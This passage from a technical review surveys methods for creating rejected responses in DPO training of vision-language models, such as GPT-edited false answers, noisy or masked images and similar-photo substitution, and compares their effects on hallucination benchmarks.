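Replacing ranked responses with corrupted ones raised the score by 0.33 on MMHal-Bench-V and by 3.6 points on LLaVA-Bench. On MMHal-Bench-V, the trained 7B model scored between the untrained 13B and 34B models from the same family, which scored 3.18 and 3.46.

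The model trained on corrupted responses does not seem to have reduced its hallucinations just by saying less. When describing MSCOCO images, it mentioned 68.7% of the annotated objects, compared with 68.0% for the model trained on ranked responses.

Using more ranked data did not reduce hallucination as much. Training on all 80,000 ranked pairs gave a score of 2.99 on MMHal-Bench-V, almost the same as training on 5,000. The larger set raised the LLaVA-Bench score to about 90.6 but lowered the POPE score to 81.8. Ranked answers can differ in detail, clarity and helpfulness as well as accuracy, so it makes sense that more of them would mainly improve general helpfulness.

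Training on the corrupted data lowered the MMVet score by 5.2 points. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that preference datasets in general lack the specialised knowledge this test requires, and that VLFeedback's varied prompts may supply some of it. But the ranked and corrupted versions both used those prompts, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps a corrupted pair teaches the model to avoid a specific falsehood but shows it little of the difference between a knowledgeable answer and a poor one. Rao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in text. Training with inserted errors raised Llama3-8B's score on one measure of truthfulness from 36.2 to 55.0 but lowered its score on a set of reasoning tasks from 68.5 to 62.9.

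The fall of 0.7 on POPE means much less. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that the official answer was incorrect or disputable in as many as 20. Some of the disputes were about whether a vehicle counts as a car or a truck.

The other results are also somewhat noisy. The paper lists the untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score as 80.9 in most tables and 79.0 in another, which suggests differences of about two points can arise without any training. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length and $\beta$, and reported the best result for each method without any measure of spread.

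### Changing the prompts and the chosen responses

The last three rows of the table show which results hold when other parts of the data change. The first of these runs used only prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, which the model had already seen during supervised fine-tuning. The LLaVA-Bench score hardly changed, but the MMHal-Bench-V score fell from 3.33 to 2.96. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be responsible, since the model now mentioned 70.4% of the annotated objects and had more chances to make a mistake.

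This weakens the main result on hallucination. Only one of the four corrupted datasets clearly beat the ranked dataset on MMHal-Bench-V, and the other three roughly matched it. No ranked dataset was restricted to LLaVA prompts, so it is unclear whether corruption would have had an advantage on those prompts. The effects on LLaVA-Bench and MMVet are more consistent. All four corrupted datasets beat the ranked one on LLaVA-Bench and did worse on MMVet.

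The last two runs tested whether the model was simply learning to imitate better answers. One took all its chosen responses from GPT-4V and the other from LLaVA 1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one in training. The weaker model's answers worked at least as well, with almost the same MMHal-Bench-V score and higher scores on the other three tests. However, GPT-4V had ranked each of these answers first for its prompt, so they were better than average.

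This is surprising because Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They trained an 8B text model on UltraFeedback prompts with answers at five levels of quality, as scored by a reward model. When the rejected responses were the worst answers, improving the chosen ones from low to best raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, from 25.8 to 36.5. Varying the quality of the rejected responses while keeping the best answers as the chosen ones made much less difference, with scores between 33.6 and 36.5.

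The way the pairs were made may explain the disagreement. Pan and colleagues paired separately written answers, which can differ in any quality that makes one answer better than another. In the corrupted data, the rejected response is a copy of the chosen one with errors added. Both have the same style and level of detail, so much of the DPO training signal about those qualities cancels out. A dataset builder who uses corruption can therefore probably manage with accurate answers from a modest model, but the model trained on the pairs probably won't learn much about writing better answers.

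### Plausibility, style and wording

The comparison between ranked and corrupted responses does not isolate the effect of plausibility. The ranked rejected responses were real answers from image-and-text models, and many of their errors were probably just as believable as GPT-4's. They also varied in style because they came from different models, and Amirloo and colleagues introduced corruption partly to remove that variation. Using corrupted responses instead made the chosen and rejected responses more alike in style and wording. It also meant that a response was labelled as rejected because GPT-4 had been told to make it false, rather than because GPT-4V had ranked it lower. Any of these changes could have produced the gain.

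The tag experiment comes closer, because the false statement can stay the same while the tag makes the error obvious, but the tag also adds a sentence to the response. An experiment on plausibility alone would keep the length, style and number of edited words constant. For the photo of four planes, it could compare "There are six planes visible in the image" with "There are ninety planes visible in the image". Both are false and differ from the correct answer by one word, but a reader without the photo is more likely to doubt the second. No such experiment on images or video seems to have been published.

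Believable errors are also not enough if the two responses differ in other ways. POVID is a dataset in which GPT-4V wrote errors into correct answers about images. When Wadhawan and colleagues trained on it, reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, quickly reached 100%, which they attribute to differences in length and style between the responses. With their own closely matched pairs, reward accuracy rose gradually and stayed below 100%.

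### Closer tests in text and video

The cleanest variation of plausibility is in text. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used school science questions such as which of several substances is a compound. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong ones, and scored each option by the difference between the log-probabilities from the two copies. Only the source of the wrong answers varied:

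- a wrong option for the same question, such as "salt water";
- an answer to a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements";
- a phrase from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano".

Accuracy was higher when the wrong answers were more plausible. It was 66% with correct answers alone, about 70% with unrelated phrases as the wrong answers, and 81% with wrong options for the same question.

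However, each copy learned its own answers by ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO, so an easy wrong answer did not lose weight as training went on. The experiment shows that plausible errors contain more useful information even without DPO's weighting. The absence of that weighting may also be why unrelated phrases still helped a little here, while gibberish added nothing in the programming experiments with DPO.

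Di and colleagues did use DPO, and compared their plausible wrong solutions with wrong solutions from ordinary sampling. The table gives the mean over seven tests for three models that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. (The averages printed in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

| Model | Before DPO | Sampled errors | Plausible errors |
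|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible errors did better than sampled errors each time, but they improved the models by less than one point. Most of the gap arose because sampled errors made the models worse. The errors also differed in kind. The sampled solutions mostly contained faulty reasoning, while the plausible ones mostly applied a wrong fact or theorem within a coherent argument.

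Results differ when difficulty means a small gap between a judge's scores for the two responses. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared sets of 5,000 text pairs and found that the set with the smallest gaps gave the worst results. On the last step of a test of multi-step instructions, the model trained on that set scored 59.4, compared with 61.3 for the set with the largest gaps. The paper attributes this to judge errors, which are more likely to reverse the order of two answers when their scores are close. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) likewise recommends a rejected response whose reward is two standard deviations below the mean for its prompt. Neither result is a reason to avoid believable false counts, since a judge who sees the photo can still score them much lower.

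The closest experiment on video varied how the errors arose. *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization* (2025) used a model's own wrong answers as rejected responses, generated from intact or damaged video. VideoChat2, a 7B model, lost an average of 3.5 points on four tests when the errors came from intact video, but gained 4.1 points when they came from video with parts of each frame masked and the frames shuffled. The researchers did not measure how believable the answers were, and they used a modified version of DPO, so the result is better evidence about where to get errors than about how plausible to make them.

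Making errors subtler can also produce rejected responses that are actually correct. Di and colleagues tested this by dropping the requirement that the rejected solution reach a wrong answer. The average on the five mathematics tests fell to 27.0, well below the 33.3 that Qwen2.5-7B had scored before DPO. Removing the reward model's score, which had favoured convincing reasoning, lowered the average much less, to 32.3. Anyone who makes errors harder to detect should therefore check the altered answers against the image to confirm that they are still false.

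## Writing rejected responses by editing a correct answer

A useful rejected response is false but believable, and otherwise resembles the chosen one. The most direct way to write one is to copy a correct answer and change a fact in it. A language model can do this cheaply. Wadhawan and colleagues spent about $300 on GPT-4o to write the 30,000 rejected responses in their dataset, VaPR, or about one cent each. Sun and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about 30 cents.

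### The procedure

The photo of four planes can serve as an example of the steps:

1. Start from a trustworthy answer, such as "There are four planes visible in the image." This is the chosen response.
2. Decide what kind of fact to change. It may be an object, an attribute such as colour, a count, a position or an inference from the picture. A question about how many planes are visible calls for a false count.
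3. Have a language model change the words that state this fact, along with any that depend on it. If the answer goes on to say that three planes are in front and one is behind, the new numbers must still add up.
4. Keep the length and style the same.
5. Vary the replacements across the dataset. If every false count were "six", the model could learn to avoid "six" without looking at any photo.
6. Check a sample of the results against the images.

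Editing a correct answer to make it wrong creates a preference pair without anyone having to judge which answer is better. This works only if the original answer is true and the edited one contradicts it. For example, an answer that counts six planes contradicts one that counts exactly four. But if the editor changes "The woman is sitting" to "The woman is smiling", both statements may be true, in which case the pair is mislabelled.

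### Errors written with the image in view

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced an early dataset of this kind, POVID, in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's 150,000 training dialogues, used the existing answers as chosen responses, and had GPT-4V write a false version of each. Sun and colleagues pointed out that some of these dialogues don't match their images, so some of the chosen responses probably contain hallucinations too.

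Unlike the editor in Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4V could see the image. For image descriptions, its instructions suggested three kinds of error:

- adding an object that often appears in such scenes but is missing from this one;
- changing the number of things or the relationship between them;
- changing an attribute, such as a colour.

One photo shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. In the rejected description, the men have fishing poles, the man who is standing in the photo is sitting, and both are watching the television. The fishing poles are a typical hallucination for multimodal models because men in small boats often have them.

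For questions that require reasoning, GPT-4V rearranged the correct answer into a reason and a result. It then wrote a second version with a mistake in the reason, and changed the result only if the mistake led to a different one. Some rejected responses therefore reach the right result through incorrect reasoning. GPT-4V wrote both answers in these pairs, so style is less likely to reveal which one is rejected.

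Zhou and colleagues also generated rejected responses from noisy images, but they tested the edited responses separately by training LLaVA-1.5 7B on them alone with DPO. The share of the model's image descriptions that mentioned at least one object absent from the image fell from 66.8% to 39.6%, and absent objects fell from 12.7% to 6.3% of all objects mentioned. Other preference data helped the same model less. After DPO on RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections, 44.6% of its descriptions still mentioned an absent object, and 56.3% did after DPO on VLFeedback.

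Improvements on other tests were smaller. The edited responses raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.42 to 2.65 and the LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 67.5, while the POPE score hardly changed (85.9 to 86.0). The table for this experiment lists the starting LLaVA-Bench score as 62.1, but in the paper's main table that score belongs to the model trained on VLFeedback.

Length may explain part of the improvement in descriptions. Wadhawan and colleagues found that the rejected response was longer in 76% of POVID's pairs, by 13 tokens on average. DPO on such pairs can teach a model to write shorter descriptions, which have fewer chances to name an absent object. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the real objects the model mentioned, which would help to separate the effect of length from a gain in accuracy. However, GPT-4's rating of the model's detailed descriptions rose from 53.4 to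 60.1 with the full method, so the descriptions probably did not become much less informative.

### Limiting the edit to one kind of fact

VaPR (2025) is a more controlled version of the same idea. GPT-4o edited the correct answer using the question but not the image. Wadhawan and colleagues chose a text-only editor because they consider language models more reliable at understanding text than multimodal models are at understanding images and text together. Replacing a stated fact is safer than adding a new object when the editor cannot see the image.

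They began with the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. They removed text-only tasks, multiple-choice questions, requests for an object's coordinates and questions about reading text in images, which left about 270,000. A keyword search then sorted these into ten categories. The word "many" in a question indicated counting, for example, and "where" indicated position. Questions with keywords from several categories went into a category for compound questions.

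GPT-4o had separate instructions for each category. For colours, it had to change nothing else unless grammar required it, and to choose new colours that were realistic for the object. Wadhawan and colleagues preferred these instructions to general ones, which often led to irrelevant changes, extra words or a different style. In the resulting pairs, "hard wood floors" became "carpeted floors", and a museum aircraft was given jet engines instead of a propeller. Another correct answer mentions four people near a truck, three in front of it and one in the background. GPT-4o changed this to six people, with five in front and one in the background, so the numbers in the false answer still add up.

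For long descriptions, GPT-4o first listed the facts, each with the phrase that stated it. A script then randomly picked between half and three quarters of them for GPT-4o to falsify. In one description, two people ride a scooter down a wet street under a purple umbrella that protects them from the rain. In the false version, the street is dry, the umbrella is red and it protects them from the sun. Such a pair is less precise than one that differs only in a single count, because the model can learn to tell the two descriptions apart by any one of the errors and may learn little about the others.

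To vary the replacements for colours and counts, the researchers kept a list of the ones GPT-4o had used most and told it to avoid them. They updated the list after every ten responses. If GPT-4o used a listed value anyway, it got a second attempt. If that also failed, the researchers returned the example to the pool to be retried later with a different list. The paper gives the length of the list as two in some places and ten in another. For long descriptions, a similar list covered the kinds of fact that GPT-4o had changed most often.

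This variety can make the errors less plausible. In one pair, a mostly white living room becomes "predominantly turquoise", and in another, an orange, blue and silver subway train becomes pink, turquoise and white. These colours are possible, but a reader without the photo might well doubt them. Dataset builders who use such a list should probably keep it short so that common colours remain available.

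Yes-or-no questions needed separate treatment because the answer to most of them in the source data is "yes". A model trained on them could learn to prefer "yes" whatever the image shows. Wadhawan and colleagues selected equal numbers of questions with each answer, and had GPT-4o reverse the answer and write both versions as full sentences. The trained models said "yes" less often on *NaturalBench*, and said "no" more often than "yes", especially LLaVA-1.5 13B. This may be a slight overcorrection, since the correct answers in that test alternate.

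Three annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, then checked 500 pairs spread across the ten categories. They looked at the image and decided whether the rejected response was wrong but close to the correct answer, as intended, or essentially the same as the chosen one. They judged 97% to be as intended, with high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). At that rate, about 900 of the 30,000 pairs would fail. The annotators did not separately record whether the chosen response was true, so the 97% is little evidence about mistakes inherited from the source data.

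### How closely the responses match

Wadhawan and colleagues compared their preference pairs with four earlier datasets. HA-DPO and POVID rely on annotations from a large commercial model, while RLAIF-V and CSR pair a model's own answers. The table gives edit distance in words and the length gap as the average difference in tokens. Short answers have up to 100 tokens.

| Dataset | Edit distance, all pairs | Edit distance, short answers | Edit distance, long answers | Length gap, all pairs |
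|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 53 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 24 | 65 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 17 | 76 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | (none) | 97 | 27 |

Telling a model to insert errors into a correct answer is not enough to keep the two responses similar. POVID's rejected responses, like VaPR's, are edited copies of correct answers, but their average edit distance is five times as large. Among POVID's short answers, the rejected response is the longer one in 90% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would be right that often, without seeing the image or reading either answer.

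VaPR also has some length imbalance. Its rejected responses count as longer in 79% of pairs, but by only one token on average, and the 79% probably includes pairs of equal length.

### Results on LLaVA and Qwen models

Wadhawan and colleagues trained six models on all 30,000 pairs. The table gives scores on each test before training, after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, and after DPO on the pairs. CV-Bench tests counting, spatial relations and judgements of depth and distance.

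| Model | LLaVA-Bench | CV-Bench | NaturalBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 64.8 / 64.0 / 76.2 | 62.1 / 59.5 / 62.9 | 12.7 / 12.2 / 14.5 | 85.9 / 83.1 / 85.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 72.3 / 71.4 / 80.5 | 62.5 / 61.5 / 64.6 | 14.9 / 13.7 / 18.2 | 86.0 / 83.9 / 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 83.2 / 69.1 / 88.1 | 66.5 / 54.5 / 69.0 | 24.3 / 15.1 / 25.7 | 86.5 / 85.5 / 88.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 92.5 / 79.6 / 96.2 | 75.7 / 67.4 / 76.3 | 30.8 / 23.7 / 32.5 | 87.3 / 86.2 / 87.3 |
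| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 98.1 / 79.8 / 97.1 | 71.5 / 60.5 / 72.7 | 25.4 / 21.2 / 26.3 | 86.3 / 84.8 / 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 101.4 / 80.2 / 101.5 | 80.1 / 69.4 / 81.1 | 32.0 / 23.8 / 32.8 | 86.3 / 82.8 / 86.9 |

The benefit of DPO is smaller for stronger models. Across ten tests, scores rose by an average of 6.5% for the LLaVA models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, relative to their starting values. More than half of the average gain for LLaVA-1.5 7B comes from two tests that GPT-4 grades, LLaVA-Bench and ConTextual (about images containing text).

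The improvements on Qwen2.5-VL were too small to mean much on any single benchmark, although scores on NaturalBench and CV-Bench rose for both model sizes and the gains passed a significance test. That test resampled only the questions, so it does not measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

Stronger models may also need more pairs. LLaVA-1.5 7B gained 5.1 points on LLaVA-Bench after training on 3,000 pairs and 11.4 after 30,000. Qwen2.5-VL 7B stayed at 32.0 on NaturalBench with 3,000 pairs and reached 32.8 only with the full dataset.

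Training with false counts like "six planes" as rejected responses did not reliably improve the models' counting. On the counting questions in CV-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 7B improved from 54.3 to 57.2, but the 13B version rose by only 0.1 points and Qwen2-VL 7B fell by 0.4. DPO can make a model less inclined to state a number just because it is likely, but may not enable the model to count correctly.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered every score in the table, so seeing good answers cannot by itself explain the models' gains. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on so few examples led to overfitting. Another likely reason for the drop is that the answers came from data made for an older model. On LLaVA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell by 21 points, towards the scores of the LLaVA models. In DPO, the rejected response is written in the same style as the chosen one, so training pushes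 the model much less towards that style.

A separate comparison tested VaPR against other kinds of rejected response, using the same training settings. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 74.4 on LLaVA-Bench with 10,000 VaPR pairs, 67.2 with POVID's 17,000 pairs, and 68.5 with pairs of its own answers to the same 10,000 questions as VaPR. For Qwen2-VL 7B, the corresponding scores were 93.6, 90.9 and 90.1, so only VaPR improved on the original model's 92.5. POVID did slightly better on POPE for both models.

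The closer match between VaPR's responses may explain its lead over POVID, but the two datasets also have different questions, chosen answers and editors, so the comparison cannot isolate that cause. The pairs of the model's own answers used the same questions as VaPR, but a fifth of those pairs were duplicates.

Models trained on errors written by the open model Qwen3-32B reached 99% of the performance of models trained on GPT-4o's errors. That figure compares whole scores rather than improvements, and the models score nearly as high without this training. Averaged over the ten tests, untrained LLaVA-1.5 7B already reaches about 95% by the same measure, and untrained Qwen2.5-VL 3B reaches 99%. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen3-32B's errors produced roughly 70% of the average gain that GPT-4o's did. This makes Qwen3-32B a weaker editor than GPT-4o, but still a useful one for anyone who cannot send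 data to a commercial model.

Qwen3-32B also made inconsistent edits when facts depended on each other. When GPT-4o changed a bathroom into a kitchen, it also changed the large bathtub into a large oven. Qwen3-32B sometimes made only the first change, leaving a contradiction that a reader could spot without the image. This happened mostly in long descriptions and abstract reasoning, so the researchers left both out and trained on 8,000 pairs instead of 10,000.

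### Use in released models

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a text-only language model to introduce "subtle but meaningful errors" into its fine-tuning conversations, for example by changing objects or attributes or by adding mistakes in calculations. The original answer became the chosen response. Meta also altered numbers and other words related to the image when training its reward model, so that the model's scores would depend on the image. It combined these pairs with human comparisons and with rejected answers sampled from its own models. DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning in human evaluations at every round, but Meta did not report how much the edited answers contributed.

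ByteDance decided against editing correct answers to train its own reward model. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models learned the patterns that distinguish edited answers from the originals and then did poorly on other data. ByteDance instead sampled several answers to questions with known solutions and had existing multimodal models check those answers.

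The two companies' approaches conflict, and neither report includes an experiment that shows which is better. ByteDance's concern is reasonable, because editing can leave traces in the wording even when it preserves length. Having the same model rewrite both responses, as in VaPR's yes-or-no pairs, should reduce the problem, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The developer Kuaishou also samples its errors from models. For questions with known correct answers, it used open models such as Qwen2.5-VL 72B to generate the rejected responses, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025). It built further pairs around tasks on which its own model did badly.

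Researchers still insert errors in 2026, now to train models that carry out tasks in several steps. *LiteSearch-VL* (Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra, 2026) trained small Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about images by searching the web. For each step of a successful search, GPT-5 wrote a plausible wrong move, such as answering too early, choosing the wrong tool, repeating an earlier query or ignoring something in the image.

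In an early audit, 54% of GPT-5's wrong moves had problems. Khaki and colleagues then banned references to images that did not exist and told GPT-5 to write as if the move were correct, without giveaway phrases such as "I might mistakenly". Those phrases are tags, like the sentence "This response is incorrect" in earlier experiments, but GPT-5 added them unprompted. After the change, the audit found no problems in the same sample. An automatic check also discarded any response that contained such phrases or revealed the correct answer.

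DPO improved accuracy only slightly, even with these precautions. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 28.4% to 29.4% for the 2B model and from 29.0% to 30.8% for the 4B model, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Khaki and colleagues suggest using the models' own mistakes next.

### Whether the model would make these errors

Their suggestion points to the main limitation of editing, which is that the errors come from the editor rather than the model being trained. If a model never mistakes four planes for six, it learns little from a pair that discourages "six planes". *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) objects that responses rewritten by an outside model often differ greatly from what the trained model would generate, and may not even be clearly wrong. *From Denoising to Refining* (2025) acknowledges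 the same weakness in its first training stage, in which a model learns to correct captions that contain inserted errors.

How serious this is depends on the edit. LLaVA-1.5 7B gives VaPR's rejected responses a higher probability than POVID's, which suggests that small edits stay closer to what the model might generate. But part of this difference comes from length, and a probable sentence may still contain an improbable error. For example, "The couches in the living room are orange" is a likely sentence except for "orange", the word that makes it wrong.

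Dataset builders can make edited errors more like the model's own by first collecting the model's wrong answers and counting each kind of mistake. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for medical models, found that most faulty responses involved misreading the image, and built 10,000 training pairs around four common types of error. The rejected item in those pairs was an image, but the same count could guide edits to text. Dataset builders can also combine edited responses with rejected responses from other sources. For videos of people expressing emotions, *Learning to Prefer Reliably* (2026) keeps the description that human annotators rejected and adds edited ones, such as a version with a claim that the video contradicts.

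Editing can also go in the opposite direction, from a wrong answer to a correct one. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), the model writes an answer and GPT-4V corrects the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. The two versions stay close in wording, and the error is one the model really made. But while a failed attempt to insert an error produces a rejected response that is true, a failed correction produces a chosen response that is false, and DPO then trains the model to hallucinate.

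## Drawing rejected responses from the model's own errors

Dataset builders can collect the model's own errors instead of asking an editor to invent them. DPO then lowers the probability of statements that the model tends to generate. However, a model's ordinary answers are often correct. If a model counts the four planes in an image correctly nine times in ten, only one answer in ten can serve as a rejected response, and dataset builders have to check the answers to find it.

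Some researchers obscure the image so that the model has to guess. They pair the guess with a known correct answer and assume, usually without checking, that the guess is worse. Others sample ordinary answers and have a person or another model correct or rank them. This takes more work, but the errors are ones the model makes with the image intact.

### Noisy images

POVID contains more than the answers that GPT-4V edited. Zhou and colleagues also collected errors that LLaVA-1.5 7B made when looking at noisy photos. They mixed each photo $v$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

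$$
v_k=\sqrt{a_k}\,v+\sqrt{1-a_k}\,\epsilon
$$

$a_k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $k$ rises. At the default of 500 steps, $a_k$ is about 0.75, which is meant to keep the scene easy for a person to recognise. The model, however, starts to rely on what usually goes together in its training text. In one example, it has to name the object beside a knife, and the right word is "plate". With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate", which is the kind of hallucination the researchers want. With more noise, "pixel" becomes the most probable word because the model has begun to describe the noise.

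Zhou and colleagues build the rejected response token by token. At each position, the model gets the noisy photo and the correct answer up to that point, not its own earlier predictions, and its most probable next token goes into the rejected response. The two responses therefore overlap heavily. The model makes these predictions during training, so its errors change as it changes.

Training on these responses alone reduced the share of image descriptions that mention an absent object from 66.8% to 50.4%. Training on the edited answers alone reduced it to 39.6%, and using both reduced it to 31.8%. The combined method adds an epoch on noisy photos after three on the edited answers, so some of its improvement over the edited answers alone may come from longer training.

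Amirloo and colleagues did not see this benefit with LLaVA 1.6-7B. When they added noisy-image responses to 5,000 of POVID's edited pairs, the MMHal-Bench-V score fell from 2.93 to 2.64 and the LLaVA-Bench score from 81.9 to 80.2. The reason may be that some of the noisy-image responses are garbled. In one, about a photo of Big Ben, the word "attraction" from the correct answer became "landraction", apparently because the model started to write "landmark" and then went back to the correct answer partway through the word. Another response reads "The jetliner in the image is blue. red."

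Such text is nonsense with or without the photo, so the model likely gave it a low probability already. DPO can lower that probability further without teaching the model anything about planes or towers, which means the text works much like a tag.

In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid nonsensical rejected responses by having the model write each one in full. To induce errors, they add noise to the vectors from the vision encoder instead of the pixels. As the noise increases for a photo of a bear, the word "bear" becomes less probable, until words such as "person" and "man" are more probable. The chosen responses are existing answers from three datasets, with about 168,000 examples in all.

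The BPO method also uses edited errors, which LLaVA's language model writes without access to the image. The model is instructed to make changes that are still "common in reality". In one worked example, the correct answer is that an apple is black and the false answer is that it is yellow, so the error matches an ordinary expectation about apples that the photo contradicts.

BPO raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's MMVet score from 31.7 to 36.8, while fine-tuning on the correct answers alone raised it to 33.3. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 45.9% to 31.9%. The probability of the chosen responses stayed roughly stable during training, so there was no sign of marked likelihood displacement.

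Pi and colleagues also tested whether the noise is necessary. Rejected responses that the model wrote with the intact image gave an MMVet score of 32.4, and those from the weakened image gave 34.3. One likely reason is that many answers from the intact image are correct, so the pairs are mislabelled. Similarly, in the video experiment with VideoChat2, errors from damaged video helped, while errors from intact video did harm. Pi and colleagues did not report how intact and weakened images compare on hallucination.

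A model's freely generated response also has its own style. Many of BPO's chosen responses are detailed captions written by GPT-4V, while LLaVA wrote the rejected ones, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to tell them apart by style.

### Hiding most of the image

Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), which Amirloo and colleagues developed at Apple, is an attempt to keep the errors fluent, close to the correct answer and typical of the model. It needs only images, questions and correct answers, with no outside model to write or judge errors. The steps are:

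1. Hide most of the image. The vision encoder turns the photo into a long series of vectors. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each, and hide the vector from the model if the number is below 0.99. About 1% of the vectors remain visible.
2. Split the correct answer into sentences and cut each sentence at a random point.
3. Have the model finish each sentence from the cut. Each new sentence follows the correct version of the earlier ones, so an invented detail in one does not affect the next. If a sentence begins with "yes" or "no", swap the word half the time, because the rest of a short answer often follows from it.
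4. Compare the result with the correct answer, using a small text model that scores similarity of meaning. If the similarity is 0.97 or higher, start again with a new mask and new cuts. On the fifth attempt, let the model write the whole answer freely and accept whatever it produces.

If the correct answer for the plane photo is cut after "There are", the model has to continue from those words. It might produce "There are two planes parked on the runway", because it completes the sentence with whatever usually comes next.

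LLaVA 1.6 encodes an image with a lot of redundancy, so even with 99% of the vectors hidden, the rest still contain rough information about the image. With 1% visible, the model described Big Ben as a tall, narrow tower that appears to be a church steeple, whereas with everything hidden it described a hand holding a smartphone. The steeple is a better rejected response because someone might make that error after a glance at the photo.

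Amirloo and colleagues also ran the procedure with noisy photos instead of hidden vectors. When they asked about the colour of a jetliner, the model replied that the plane was not visible because of pixelation. When asked for the names on a street sign, it said the image was blurry, whereas with hidden vectors it invented "Broadway" and "Spring Street". Correct answers never mention blur, so a response that does is easy to reject without looking at the photo.

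The similarity check does not catch responses that differ from the correct answer only because they say the image is too blurry to judge. After five attempts, more than 99% of the noisy-image responses counted as different from the correct answer, compared with about 93% when the whole image was hidden. Most of the noisy-image responses differed only because they said the image was too blurry.

The table gives results for LLaVA 1.6-7B after DPO. All trained versions used the same 5,000 prompts and chosen responses from POVID. The last column is the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned when describing MSCOCO photos.

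| Rejected responses | MMHal-Bench-V | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMVet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 2.75 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4V's edits | 2.93 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8% |
| BDHS with noisy photos | 2.48 | 88.6 | 84.5 | 41.4 | 75.2% |
| BDHS with hidden vectors | 2.71 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 43.4 | 75.6% |
| BDHS with hidden vectors, written during training | 2.99 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 43.1 | 74.1% |

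Hiding the vectors worked better than adding noise on every measure. Reducing the noise did not help, since the MMHal-Bench-V score stayed between 2.38 and 2.49 at every level from 100 to 500 steps. Continuing from the correct answer also improved the MMHal-Bench-V score, which was 2.71 for the full procedure and 2.51 when the model wrote whole answers freely with 99% of the vectors hidden. The LLaVA-Bench score hardly changed.

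Even so, BDHS did not reduce hallucination on MMHal-Bench-V unless the model generated the rejected responses during training. It most clearly made the model's answers fuller and more helpful. The trained model mentioned more of the objects actually in the image, and this added detail may have hidden an improvement in accuracy.

Amirloo and colleagues also compared BDHS with GPT-4's plausible corruptions on 5,000 VLFeedback prompts. The model trained with BDHS scored 2.87 on MMHal-Bench-V and 86.7 on LLaVA-Bench, while the model trained on GPT-4's corruptions scored 3.01 and 88.6. BDHS did slightly better on POPE and MMVet. These gaps are small, so a developer without access to a commercial model loses little performance by using BDHS, but the results show no sign that errors made with a weakened view of the image are better than good edits.

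BDHS also does not check whether the rejected response is false. In one of the noisy-photo tests, the model identified the subject as the Elizabeth Tower in London, the official name of the Big Ben clock tower. If the wording of such a response differs enough from the correct answer, the procedure uses it as the rejected response and creates a mislabelled pair.

### Similar photos and missing objects

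Giving the model the wrong photo can also induce realistic mistakes. In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o mini to blank out the words in a correct answer that refer to objects, attributes or relationships. They then search the training set for a similar photo and have the model fill in the blanks based on that photo. If the completed answer is too close in meaning to the original, they try the next most similar photo. The substitute photo is sharp, so it shouldn't lead the model to mention blur.

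The completed answer may still be true of the original photo. In the paper's illustration, a man and his dog are "jogging or walking" along a shoreline "where the land meets the water". The completed version has them walking or standing where the ocean meets the beach. Only "standing" could be wrong, and a person looking at a still photo might not be able to tell whether it is.

The rejected responses on their own had little effect. With ordinary DPO on 11,000 images, LLaVA-1.5 7B gained at most 0.13 points on the three versions of POPE and at most 0.24 on two tests of general question answering. Most of Re-Align's larger gains came from an added loss term that uses the similar photo as a rejected image. However, these tests require short answers, so they may not measure improvements in longer descriptions.

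In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a typical object from a photo and keep the photo if the model still reports the object. In a photo of a bathroom, for example, an object detector finds the sink. The researchers mask the sink, run the detector again, and repeat until it finds no sink. The model then describes the altered photo ten times. If at least five descriptions mention a sink, the photo is suitable for training that model.

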